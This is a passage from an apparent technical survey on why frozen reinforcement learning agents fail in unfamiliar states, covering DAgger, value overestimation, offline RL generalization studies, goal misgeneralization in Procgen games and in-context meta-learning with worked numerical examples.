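The same paper introduces DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which trains the policy in states that it reaches itself. The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations. It then runs its own policy, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it visited. The learner adds these answers to its dataset, trains on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the best policy produced along the way satisfies

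J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the states collected in all N rounds. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong turn costs the parcel robot three steps, u is 3. With 100 steps and ε_N at 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 0.3 plus the constant, and it grows in proportion to the length of the task.

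This linear bound depends on several assumptions. An expert must be available to label any state the learner reaches. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The learning method must be "no-regret", meaning its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The simple form above also assumes unlimited runs in each round. Finally, the learner must be able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong action puts the robot in the canal for the rest of the day, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

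Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A controller that learned only from the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a controller that learned only from the expert often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped over obstacles, so more expert data did not help with this mistake.

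In later theory, the danger depends on the type of action. According to the review in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound more mildly when states and actions are discrete, and a different training loss may remove the harmful dependence on task length. Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even for learners that do as well as possible on the expert's own states. Longer demonstrations do not remove the problem. With exponential growth of 10% a step, for example, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100.

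These results support the third premise but don't involve value estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues draw the same distinction when they explain why their passive agents fail. Bootstrapping can make a network's outputs drift during training, but small output errors also change how the agent behaves at test time, and therefore which states it reaches next.

An agent that learned online should also stray less than one that learned from logs, at least in the environment where it trained, because it trained in the states that its own policy reached. DAgger also trains a policy in the states it reaches, but uses an expert's answers instead of rewards.

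### Are the unchecked estimates too high?

A network does not necessarily overestimate the value of unfamiliar options, as Fujimoto and colleagues noted when discussing extrapolation error. The premise requires only that some estimates be too high, which is likely whenever the errors vary. But if most estimates were too low, the robot would usually stay on the main road and seldom act on an overestimate.

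Another objection comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), which found that a network's predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, rather than becoming erratic as many researchers expect. The constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input.

If value networks behave this way, their estimates in very unfamiliar states should be moderate. For a network trained to minimise squared error, the best guess without useful information about the state is the average of its training targets. Suppose that average is 11 for the parcel robot. In a flooded district where every street is worth 0, its network would value each street at about 11. These estimates would all be far too high, but they would give the robot no reason to prefer one street over another.

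Reversion to an average can still mislead an agent that compares a familiar option with an unfamiliar one. If the robot values an unknown street at 11, it will ignore that street when the familiar one is worth 17 and choose it when the familiar one is worth only 6, whatever the unknown street is really worth. Such an agent would take more chances on unknown options when its known ones are poor. That could be useful for an online learner, which would discover what the unknown street is worth, but a frozen agent would make the same gamble each time.

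The finding describes what often happens far from the data. Large errors can still occur nearby, where a network's predictions still vary from one action to the next, so the finding makes the fourth premise less alarming but does not refute it. How much an overestimate matters depends on whether it changes the agent's choice.

### Four ways of choosing an action

The fifth premise fits some designs much better than others. It exactly fits an agent that chooses by value, such as DQN. Each time such an agent acts, it picks the option with the highest estimated value, which favors options it has overestimated. In the earlier example of ten equally good options, it overrates its pick by 1.54 points on average.

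A policy network that never learned from a critic has no such rule. It might have learned by imitating an expert, or directly from observed rewards with an algorithm such as REINFORCE. If a separately trained critic rates this network's choices among the ten options, and those choices are unrelated to the critic's errors, the average error for the chosen option is 0. The critic may be badly wrong about some options, but its errors don't make the agent more likely to choose them.

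Some methods of this kind use a critic during training, but only to estimate how much reward the agent usually gets from a state. They subtract this estimate from the observed reward to measure whether an action did better than usual. The estimate is the same for every action in the state, so an error in it does not favour any action on average. The critic has more influence in versions that also replace part of the observed reward with its estimates.

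A policy can be independent of a critic's errors and still be bad. In the earlier example with options worth −1, 0 and 1, choosing by estimated value earned 0.68 on average. A network whose preferences were unrelated to both the errors and the true values would have averaged 0. In unfamiliar states, a policy network can favor bad actions and keep choosing them for as long as its weights stay fixed. The weak form of the argument therefore still applies to it, though the strong form does not.

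An actor trained against a critic lies between these cases. In the example with ten equal options, suppose that the actor's strength of preference for each option has a correlation of 0.5 with the critic's error, and that both are normally distributed. The critic then overrates the actor's chosen option by 0.77 points on average, half as much as under direct choice by value. Harder training against the critic would raise this correlation, while a rule that keeps the actor close to recorded actions should keep it low.

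Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied how strongly the critic influences the actor in TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that trains its actor to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to the recorded actions. Across nine simulated walking tasks, the mean score was 66.6 at weak settings, 41.9 at stronger ones and 19.3 at the strongest. The share of tests with a mean score below 20 rose from zero to 28% and then 67%.

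The finished actor's choices account for only part of this decline. In TD3+BC, the actor also supplies the actions for the critic's targets, so a stronger pull can damage the critic as well. Choi and colleagues also trained chains of four actors, each kept close to the one before. Only the first supplies actions for the targets, and only the last is deployed. At the stronger settings, these chains averaged 79.9, compared with 41.9 without the chain, although the last actor moved further from the recorded actions than the first. This suggests that much of the original damage came through the targets, which stop changing when the agent is frozen. At the strongest settings, the chains also did badly, averaging 41.4.

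Another of their comparisons uses a critic from IQL, whose targets depend on recorded actions and not on the actor. In two tasks with expert data, an actor trained to maximise this critic's estimates failed, while one that imitated the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rated highly, kept a high score. Neither actor could have damaged the critic, so the difference must come from how they used it. Choi and colleagues caution that equal settings did not allow the two actors to move equally far, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of maximisation.

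An actor's errors in unfamiliar states also have a different origin from those of an agent that chooses by value. In the update that Fujimoto and colleagues give, training adjusts the actor's weights to maximise the average of

Q(s, π(s))

over states s in the *stored data*. The actor therefore learns to exploit the critic's errors in those states. In a new state, it does not look for the highest estimate; it produces whatever action its fixed weights imply. A habit that exploited the critic during training, such as always taking narrow streets, may carry over. But an error that the critic makes only in the new state cannot attract the actor.

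Search guided by a value network can strengthen or weaken the selection of errors. The agent uses a model to predict the results of several actions in a row and the value network to rate the final states. Ni and colleagues call this test-time planning and list it among the ways an agent can adapt without changing its weights. If the model is accurate, the search can expose an overestimate before the agent acts on it. The robot might value the alley at 14 but find, by searching two steps ahead, that it ends at a wall.

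The search also compares many more estimates. With ten options at each of three steps, it reaches 1,000 end states. If all are worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 3.24 too high. Discounting over three steps at γ = 0.9 reduces this to 2.36, which is still more than the overestimate of 1.54 from choosing directly among ten options.

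If the agent instead averages the estimated values of the 100 end states that follow each first action, the errors largely cancel, and the estimate for the chosen action is only about 0.11 too high. But a plain average undervalues an action that is good only with the right follow-up. The errors would also cancel less if neighbouring end states shared them, as they probably would with a neural network. And if the model is itself learned, the search may prefer sequences of actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

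### Predictions that would separate the two forms

The strong and weak forms both predict low scores in unfamiliar states, so a low score there is not evidence for one over the other. A large gap between expected and actual reward does not distinguish them either. A robot that values every street in a flooded district at 11 will receive less reward than it expected wherever it goes, even though its estimates did not lead it to a worse street.

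Better tests would use a simulator that lets researchers return to the same unfamiliar state, try each option and record what follows. The table gives the predictions for an agent that chooses by value.

| Test | If the strong form is right | If only the weak form is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the overestimate of the chosen option with the average error of all the options | The difference is larger than in familiar states | The difference is no larger than in familiar states |
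| Add more unfamiliar options that are no better than the existing ones | The agent earns less | The agent's reward changes little |
| Replace the choice by value with a policy network that learned from the same data without a critic | The agent chooses overrated options less often | It makes about as many costly mistakes |
| Let the agent learn again, still acting greedily | Many of the bad choices stop after a few visits | Many continue until the agent explores or gets help |

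The last test works because greedy learners correct overestimates far more readily than underestimates. Researchers would have to choose states from which the agent can recover and a network with little sharing between options, so that slow or unstable learning would not hide the effect.

Researchers could also test the argument by freezing two agents of the same design, one trained online and the other offline, after matching their scores in familiar states. If the strong form of the argument holds, both should favour overrated options about equally often in states new to both. In familiar states, the agent trained offline should more often favour untried actions that it overrates than the agent trained online does.

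## How frozen policies behave in unfamiliar states

If a frozen agent fails because it meets unfamiliar states, it should act well in the states its training data cover and badly in the states its own actions lead to. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) measured this difference for policies trained offline.

### Errors in the states a policy reaches

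Park and colleagues suspected that offline learning often goes wrong because of the policy, not just the bad value estimates that researchers usually blame. To check, they took the policy's action and an expert policy's action in each state and squared the difference. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the policy at 12, the error is 4. They averaged these errors over three sets of states.

| Measure | States it covers |
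|---|---|
| Training error | Recorded states that the learner trained on (95% of the episodes) |
| Validation error | Recorded states held back from training (the other 5%) |
| Evaluation error | States that the policy reaches when it runs |

A policy that has only memorised its data has a low training error and a high validation error. If a policy acts well in the states the data collectors visited but strays into others, its training and validation errors are both low, but its evaluation error is high.

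Park and colleagues used six simulated tasks. A four-legged robot walked through a medium and a large maze, a robot arm did jobs in a kitchen, and a robotic hand handled a pen, a hammer and a door. In each task, agents trained offline with IQL and then continued training online, where they collected data from the states they reached.

In many of the tasks, online learning reduced only the evaluation error, while the training and validation errors often did not change at all. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of the agent's reward. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can in the states their data cover, and that performance depends mainly on what the policy does in other states.

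This is good evidence that policies reach states their training has not prepared them for. It is weaker evidence about why they fail there, because all three measures compare actions and none involves a value estimate. A flat training error also may not be low. The evaluation error can fall because a policy learns to act in difficult states or because it learns to avoid them. Park and colleagues point out that a policy can score badly by choosing a good action that differs from the expert's.

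In one side experiment, they trained two imitation policies without a critic in the large maze and gave each the robot's position in a different numerical form. Both forms contained the same information, and the two policies had nearly identical training and validation errors. Yet one performed much better, and the difference appeared only in the evaluation error. The form of a network's input can therefore determine whether it performs well in new states, even when it hasn't learned a value function.

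### Following a frozen critic into new states

Park and colleagues also tried using the critic while the policy was running. In on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), the policy proposes an action a, and the agent then shifts it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The symbol ∇ₐQ is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, and β sets the size of the shift. Suppose the policy outputs a steering angle of 0.20 and the critic's estimate rises by 0.5 per unit of extra steering. With β at 0.3, the agent steers at 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, while both networks stay frozen.

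One method, called test-time training, keeps updating the policy on the states it visits. It trains the policy to choose actions that the critic values more highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Because the critic never changes and the method doesn't use the rewards the agent receives, it cannot correct the critic's overestimates.

The tests covered eight tasks, including mazes, kitchen jobs and walking robots. Both methods did better than ordinary IQL on many of them, often by a wide margin. They also did better than a method that draws 16 candidate actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

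These gains are evidence against the strong form of the argument, in which a frozen agent makes mistakes because it chooses overestimated actions. The critic had no evidence about the new states, so if its estimates there had been mostly misleading, following them more closely should have lowered the scores. The slopes of its estimates must therefore have pointed toward better actions more often than not.

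The conditions were favourable, though. IQL computes its targets from recorded actions, so its critic avoids the worst overestimates, and the new states lay in the same maze or kitchen as the old ones. Park and colleagues also set β separately for different groups of tasks, from 0.0003 in the kitchen to 1 for some walking robots.

Some of the gain may have come from OPEX making up for a weakness in the original actor's training, which would help in familiar states as well as new ones. The actor had learned by imitating recorded actions, with extra weight on those the critic rated highly. In the same study, this way of training made poor use of the critic. On one walking task it scored 99, while an actor that maximised the critic's estimates and stayed close to the data scored 191. If the critic overrates an alley, OPEX would still steer towards it every morning, because it adjusts actions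 in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

### New levels of the same game

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, to test agents in environments they had not trained in. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some and test them on others. They collected a million transitions of expert play on 200 levels from an online agent trained with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. They then trained six kinds of offline learner on these data and tested them on unseen levels without further learning.

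All six methods scored below the online agent on the unseen levels. The best was plain imitation, which copies the recorded actions and does not estimate values. The other five were CQL, IQL, a third offline reinforcement learning method, and two methods based on transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

The methods that learn values did worse than imitation, which does not learn them, on both the unseen levels and the 200 training levels. Their worse performance on unseen levels therefore doesn't clearly support the strong form. Mediratta and colleagues then mixed the expert's play with that of a weaker agent, and imitation still did best. On these mixed data, the average drop from training levels to unseen levels was about the same for every method. If overestimates were especially harmful in new levels, the methods that learn values should have had a larger drop.

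Imitation also did worse than the online agent, and overestimates cannot explain that. Besides acting for itself, the online agent had the advantage of having learned from its early failures, while the expert dataset contained only the finished agent's play.

To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the same methods on a single level. With expert data, most methods did about as well as the online agent in most games. With mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat imitation in most games, as in earlier research. The value-based methods therefore began to perform poorly when the data came from many levels.

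Training on more levels improved every offline method on unseen levels, while adding more data without more variety did not. Imitation also did best in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent learned from human demonstrations and then had to find products matching written requests it had not seen.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the poor performance of value-based methods. They prove that if developers pool data from several environments without labelling which environment each record came from, a learner cannot distinguish the result from data collected in one average environment. That average is distorted because, for each action, it gives more weight to environments whose records contain that action more often.

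Their example applies to a parcel robot that serves two equally common towns, V and W, and cannot tell which one it is in. Couriers in V nearly always go left and occasionally take the middle street. Couriers in W always go right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in V | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward in W | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| True average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average in the records | 1 | 0 | 1 |

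The middle street is the best choice, but the robot learns to go left or right and earns 0 on average. Its estimates fit the records perfectly but are too high, because couriers went left only in the town where doing so earned a reward. An online learner would get a lower reward than it estimated the first time it went left in W.

An imitator would do hardly any better in this example, since it too would nearly always go left or right. The proof also assumes the state does not reveal the environment, but a Procgen screen shows at least part of the level. So this can only partly explain why imitation did better in Procgen.

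Offline data can support better transfer than these offline reinforcement learning methods achieved. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trained agents in episodes generated by a world model, concentrating on the most informative ones. Its agents outscored the offline methods on unseen levels of each of seven Procgen games.

### Pessimism in new states

Wang and colleagues keep the usual penalty for poorly covered actions but apply it to each environment separately. Their algorithms estimate pessimistically how well a candidate policy would do in each environment, then look for the policy with the best average. For one of them, the expected shortfall from the best policy in new environments of the same kind is at most about

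√(log N / n) + U

where n is the number of environments in the dataset, N measures how many different policies the learner can choose from, and U is the average uncertainty along the best policy's path. Better coverage of that path reduces U. The square root shrinks only with more environments, and it takes four times as many to halve it. This fits Mediratta and colleagues' finding that more levels helped and more data alone did not.

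A penalty can also do harm in new states. Training applies it to the states in the data, and the network's shared weights extend it to other states in whatever pattern the network has learned. According to *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), this pattern matters more than the size of the penalty.

The experiment used a simulated arm with two joints. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The arm trains with its shoulder at four points, 90 degrees apart, and is then tested all around the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so the task has a symmetry that a good policy should share.

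Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks on values they had deliberately lowered. In the symmetric version, they lowered the values for the same situation by the same amount at all four points. In the asymmetric version, these reductions were not all the same, but the best action still had the highest value at every training point. The table gives the average return at new points over 50 runs. The highest possible return is about 1.

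| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric penalties did no harm even when ten times as large as the highest possible return. Larger ones helped, perhaps because they widened the gap between the values of good and bad actions. Asymmetric penalties did more harm as they grew. With the largest asymmetric penalty, the network scored only 0.51 even at the training points, so new positions do not explain all of the drop to 0.23.

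Weltevrede and colleagues proved matching results for infinitely wide networks. A symmetric penalty of any size still allows the best possible behaviour in new states, with high probability, if the best action's value is far enough above the others. In some cases, a mild asymmetric penalty is certain to fail while a much larger symmetric one succeeds.

In ordinary offline learning, the gaps in the dataset determine which values the penalty lowers. Suppose two districts have identical junctions, and couriers tried both the main road and the lane in the first district but only the lane in the second. The penalty then lowers the value of the main road only in the second district, and the robot learns to treat identical junctions differently. In a third district with the same layout, its choice will depend on which of the two districts is more similar in the network's representation.

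When the training data came from a single shoulder position, IQL scored 0.49 at new positions with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Adding rotated copies of the data raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.61. Penalising the actor for giving different outputs on the original and the rotated copy raised them further, to 0.98 and 0.85. Both methods require developers to know the symmetry in advance, and the results come from one simple task. But the results show that lowering uncertain estimates, the natural remedy for the strong form, can lead to bad choices in new states.

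### Three algorithms after a change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares DQN, which picks actions by their estimated value, with A2C and PPO, which pick actions with a policy network and need their critics only during training.

The agents crossed a 30-by-30 grid to reach a target, avoiding ten obstacles and seeing only the squares around them. After 250 of 400 episodes, one feature of the task changed. The table gives the average success rates before and after the change.

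| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts on another side | 96% → 55% | 81% → 72% | 73% → 59% |
| Obstacles begin to move | 96% → 80% | 81% → 59% | 73% → 46% |
| View shifts by one square | 96% → 44% | 81% → 56% | 73% → 76% |
| Rewards change | 96% → 75% | 81% → 63% | 73% → 68% |
| Agent rounds its action scores | 96% → 87% | 81% → 82% | 73% → 81% |

DQN lost the most in four of the five cases, as the strong form would predict, but we can't conclude from this experiment that choosing by value was the cause. DQN had the highest success rate before the change and so had the most to lose, while PPO was still improving when the change came. All three agents also kept learning after the change, so the figures combine the initial damage with the recovery. DQN trains on a replay buffer, which may still contain old transitions that no longer apply, whereas A2C and PPO train on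 fresh experience. Each algorithm had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each change, before any new learning. But they measure success as an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode can change the average by at most 0.02. A better test would freeze the agents at equal success rates before the change and then run each for many episodes. Ideally, the agents would differ only in how they choose actions.

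The same paper collects benchmark results for policies that stayed frozen. In one benchmark, a PPO policy controlling a simulated running robot scored 5,751 under normal conditions. Adding a little random noise to its observations cut the score by 84%, to 901. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing their estimated values, so a frozen policy can fail badly even without choosing that way. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because noise hides information from any agent.

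How much an agent's performance drops depends heavily on what changes. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to the running robot's actions reduced its performance by only 34%. In a driving simulator, an agent that scored about 92 in training scored 90 after a mild change in weather and lighting, but only 13 on unfamiliar road layouts.

### Skilled agents that pursue the wrong thing

An agent can also keep its skills in unfamiliar states but use them for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it, in modified Procgen games with agents trained online with PPO.

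In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the dangers, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than it would have if it couldn't see the coin, so the coin may have had some influence.

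When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often at test time, and more such levels helped further. Self-correction can explain why so few were enough. In those levels, an agent that runs to the end gets no reward and can learn that it overestimated the value of running there. When the coin is always at the end, running there is always rewarded, so the agent has no error to correct, however long it trains online.

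*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a different kind of variety in the training levels. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

A subtler example comes from the game Keys and Chests, in which the agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

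It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

### Value errors or wrong goals?

The CoinRun agent had a critic, so Langosco and colleagues could check whether the critic's value estimates showed the same mistake. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore overestimates the return when the agent has run past the coin and reaches the end, because its estimate is high there but the agent gets no reward.

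The agent ran on because its actor had learned to move right, not because of this overestimate. In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or turned back. This agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall, and in training both the wall and moving right had always gone together with the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

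The two descriptions would be much harder to tell apart in an agent that chooses by value. Suppose such an agent, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, has learned that reaching the end is worth 10 points. It is four steps from the end, and the coin is three steps behind the agent.

| | Turn back | Run on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| True value if the agent then heads for the coin | 8.1 | 6.6 |

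The agent keeps running because it overestimates the value of running on by 0.7 points and underestimates the value of turning back by 2.2. If it never turns back, it gets 0 instead of the 7.3 it expected. We can equally describe these errors as the agent pursuing the wrong goal, because both estimates would be exactly right in a game that rewarded reaching the end.

Value errors often do not reflect a consistent goal. If a robot overrates one alley, underrates the next and overrates a bridge, no single alternative reward explains all three errors. Researchers could therefore use the following tests to check whether an agent's errors have a common pattern.

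| Test | Scattered value errors | Wrong goal | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare estimates with actual results in many new states | Errors differ from state to state, and the agent picks overrated options | The estimates fit another reward | The agent fails even where it rates the options correctly |
| Train again from different random weights | Many mistakes change | The mistakes mostly stay the same | The agent still fails, but in varying ways |
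| Move the thing the agent seems to seek | No consistent effect | The agent goes after it | The agent rarely reaches it |

These tests suit an agent that chooses actions by their estimated values. When an actor chooses the actions, the comparison with value estimates shows only what its critic has learned, as in the case of the passable wall, so researchers have to infer the actor's goal from its behaviour.

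Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in repeated training runs. Networks that start from different random weights should make different random errors, so this consistency suggests that the training levels caused the behaviour. It also makes the common safeguard of lowering an estimate when several networks' estimates differ look weak, because networks that have all learned to assign a high value to the end wall would give similar estimates.

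One formal test distinguishes a wrong goal from lost competence. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to a policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere. The test has to consider every possible goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't separate a wrong goal from value errors, because an agent that heads for one badly overrated place looks goal-directed too.

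Resuming training would probably correct some wrong goals faster than others. The CoinRun agent gets no reward when it misses the coin, which is a clear signal. An agent that collects too many keys still opens the chests and only loses time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 20-step detour reduces the value of the chest at the end of it by about 18%, a much smaller shortfall than losing the whole reward.

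Developers can make such signals more common by choosing the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes this approach in Keys and Chests. An agent's regret in a level is the most reward it could have earned minus the reward it did earn, and minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest regret across levels. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that pursues chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, its detours to collect keys delay the reward, so its regret is higher. Training that concentrates on high-regret levels should therefore favour those that expose the wrong goal, even if they are rare.

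An agent may also be able to correct a wrong goal without being told when it earns a reward in the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) trained one agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right, and it learned the wrong goal. Another agent kept learning after the coin had moved, using only the new levels without their rewards, and went on to pursue the coin.

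## Learning within an episode and adapting at test time

A frozen agent computes its action from its input. If that input includes a record of what the agent has just tried, the same weights can produce a different action after a failure. An agent with such a memory may be able to stop acting on an overestimate without further training.

### Learning in memory instead of weights

If the agent that overrated action B learns online, it corrects the estimate by changing its weights. A recurrent network could instead store the estimate in its hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next, and lower it after each try that earns less reward than estimated, until the agent switches to A. The weights can stay fixed while the estimate falls because they hold the rule for lowering it.

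Training can produce such a rule without anyone writing it. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network that receives the current state, its last action, the reward, and a signal when an episode ends. The network keeps its hidden state across several episodes of one task, then starts the next task with a blank one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

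The best action differs from task to task, so the weights can't store it. The network has to find it in each task and store it in the hidden state. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this objective also encourages exploration, because an agent that learns about the task early gets more reward in later episodes.

Duan and colleagues tested the trained network on new bandit problems, in which each action gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average total reward. The Gittins index is a near-optimal method for these problems.

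| Method | 10 actions, 100 tries | 50 actions, 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.9 | 249.6 |
| Greedy choice | 77.1 | 402.8 |
| UCB | 82.4 | 457.6 |
| Gittins index | 82.8 | 463.7 |
| RL² | 83.5 | 438.9 |

The network fell behind on the larger problem even though it was large enough to do well. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index.

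They also trained a network to find a target in mazes from camera images, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes of the same size, successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. The agent usually remembered where the target was, but it sometimes forgot and searched again. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, the second run was at least as short as the first in 71% of cases, compared with 92% in the smaller mazes.

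This drop shows a limit of learning in memory. The learning rule comes from training and is stored in the weights, which are fixed after deployment. If a new task differs too much from the training tasks, the rule may work badly, and the agent can't repair it.

How long the memory lasts also matters. Suppose the parcel robot has five chances a day to take the overrated alley and loses 6.3 points each time it does. Without memory, it loses 31.5 points a day. Remembering its first bad trip cuts that to 6.3, but if its operators clear the memory every night, it repeats the mistake every day and loses 630 points over 100 days.

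Transformers can learn in a similar way from the records in their context window. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviews several projects that trained transformers to do this using the histories of reinforcement learners or experts. According to theory it cites, such transformers can carry out standard exploration methods, including UCB and Thompson sampling.

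### Why the best fixed policy has to adapt

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent needs to adapt in new situations even when it can see everything relevant. They imagine a robot that feeds otters in zoos. Every zoo provides a map showing the otters' enclosure. The robot can follow the map or look through the windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time.

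In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours using the map. It will misread some maps in new zoos. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it will do better by looking through the windows, although that was never the best strategy in training.

The new map contains the answer, but the robot has not seen enough maps to read it reliably. In practice, it is as if the location were missing from the robot's input. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Many possible environments M are consistent with the training data D, and each has some probability given those data. A test episode is then like a random draw of one of these environments, without the agent knowing which. The policy's expected reward at test time is

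J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is its expected reward in environment M. The equation holds if the probabilities assigned to environments before training were correct.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an epistemic POMDP because the agent's limited knowledge makes the environment partly unobservable. The best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, since the results of early actions are evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may need to act at random.

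One of their proofs uses two equally likely environments and three actions.

| | Stay | Switch 1 | Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in environment A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Reward in environment B | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Staying is the best policy for an agent without memory, although it is not the best action in either environment. An agent with memory can try Switch 1 once, losing 0.5 on average, and learn from the reward which environment it is in. Over ten steps, it earns 8.5 on average, while the agent that stays earns 0.

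A policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment can still be a poor choice. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of environments and −200 in the rest, while the alternative always gives 0. Always taking the action loses 1.01 per step on average, twice as much as choosing between the two actions by coin toss.

### Guessing the same label twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on photographs of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture, up to a total of 20 guesses.

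DQN was trained on 10,000 pictures, with a replay buffer that contained every possible guess for every picture, so it had no gaps in its experience of them. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended, receiving −1 each time. This is a clear case of the strong form of the argument, because the agent was frozen and the picture did not change, so the label it overrated kept the highest estimate.

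Two small changes to the agent improved its results on new pictures without affecting its results on the training pictures. One made the agent guess at random after a wrong first guess. The other made it work by elimination, trying labels from most to least likely.

For example, suppose only three labels are possible for a picture, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Policy | Expected reward |
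|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | −8 |
| Guess at random every time, in the best proportions | −1.7 |
| Guess the most likely label, then at random | −1.2 |
| Eliminate labels in order of probability | −0.5 |

The repeated guess is wrong 40% of the time and then loses 20 points. Elimination loses 1 point in 30% of cases and 2 points in 10%. Random guessing does best when it picks each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. It should guess the less likely labels more often than they are correct, because a policy that rarely guesses them loses many points when one of them is right.

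Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn to rule out wrong guesses. Once it knows every training picture, its first guess is always right, so what it would do after a wrong guess has no effect on its reward. Adding a memory would therefore not be enough, because the agent also needs training in which it makes mistakes and can recover from them. RL² provides this by changing the task.

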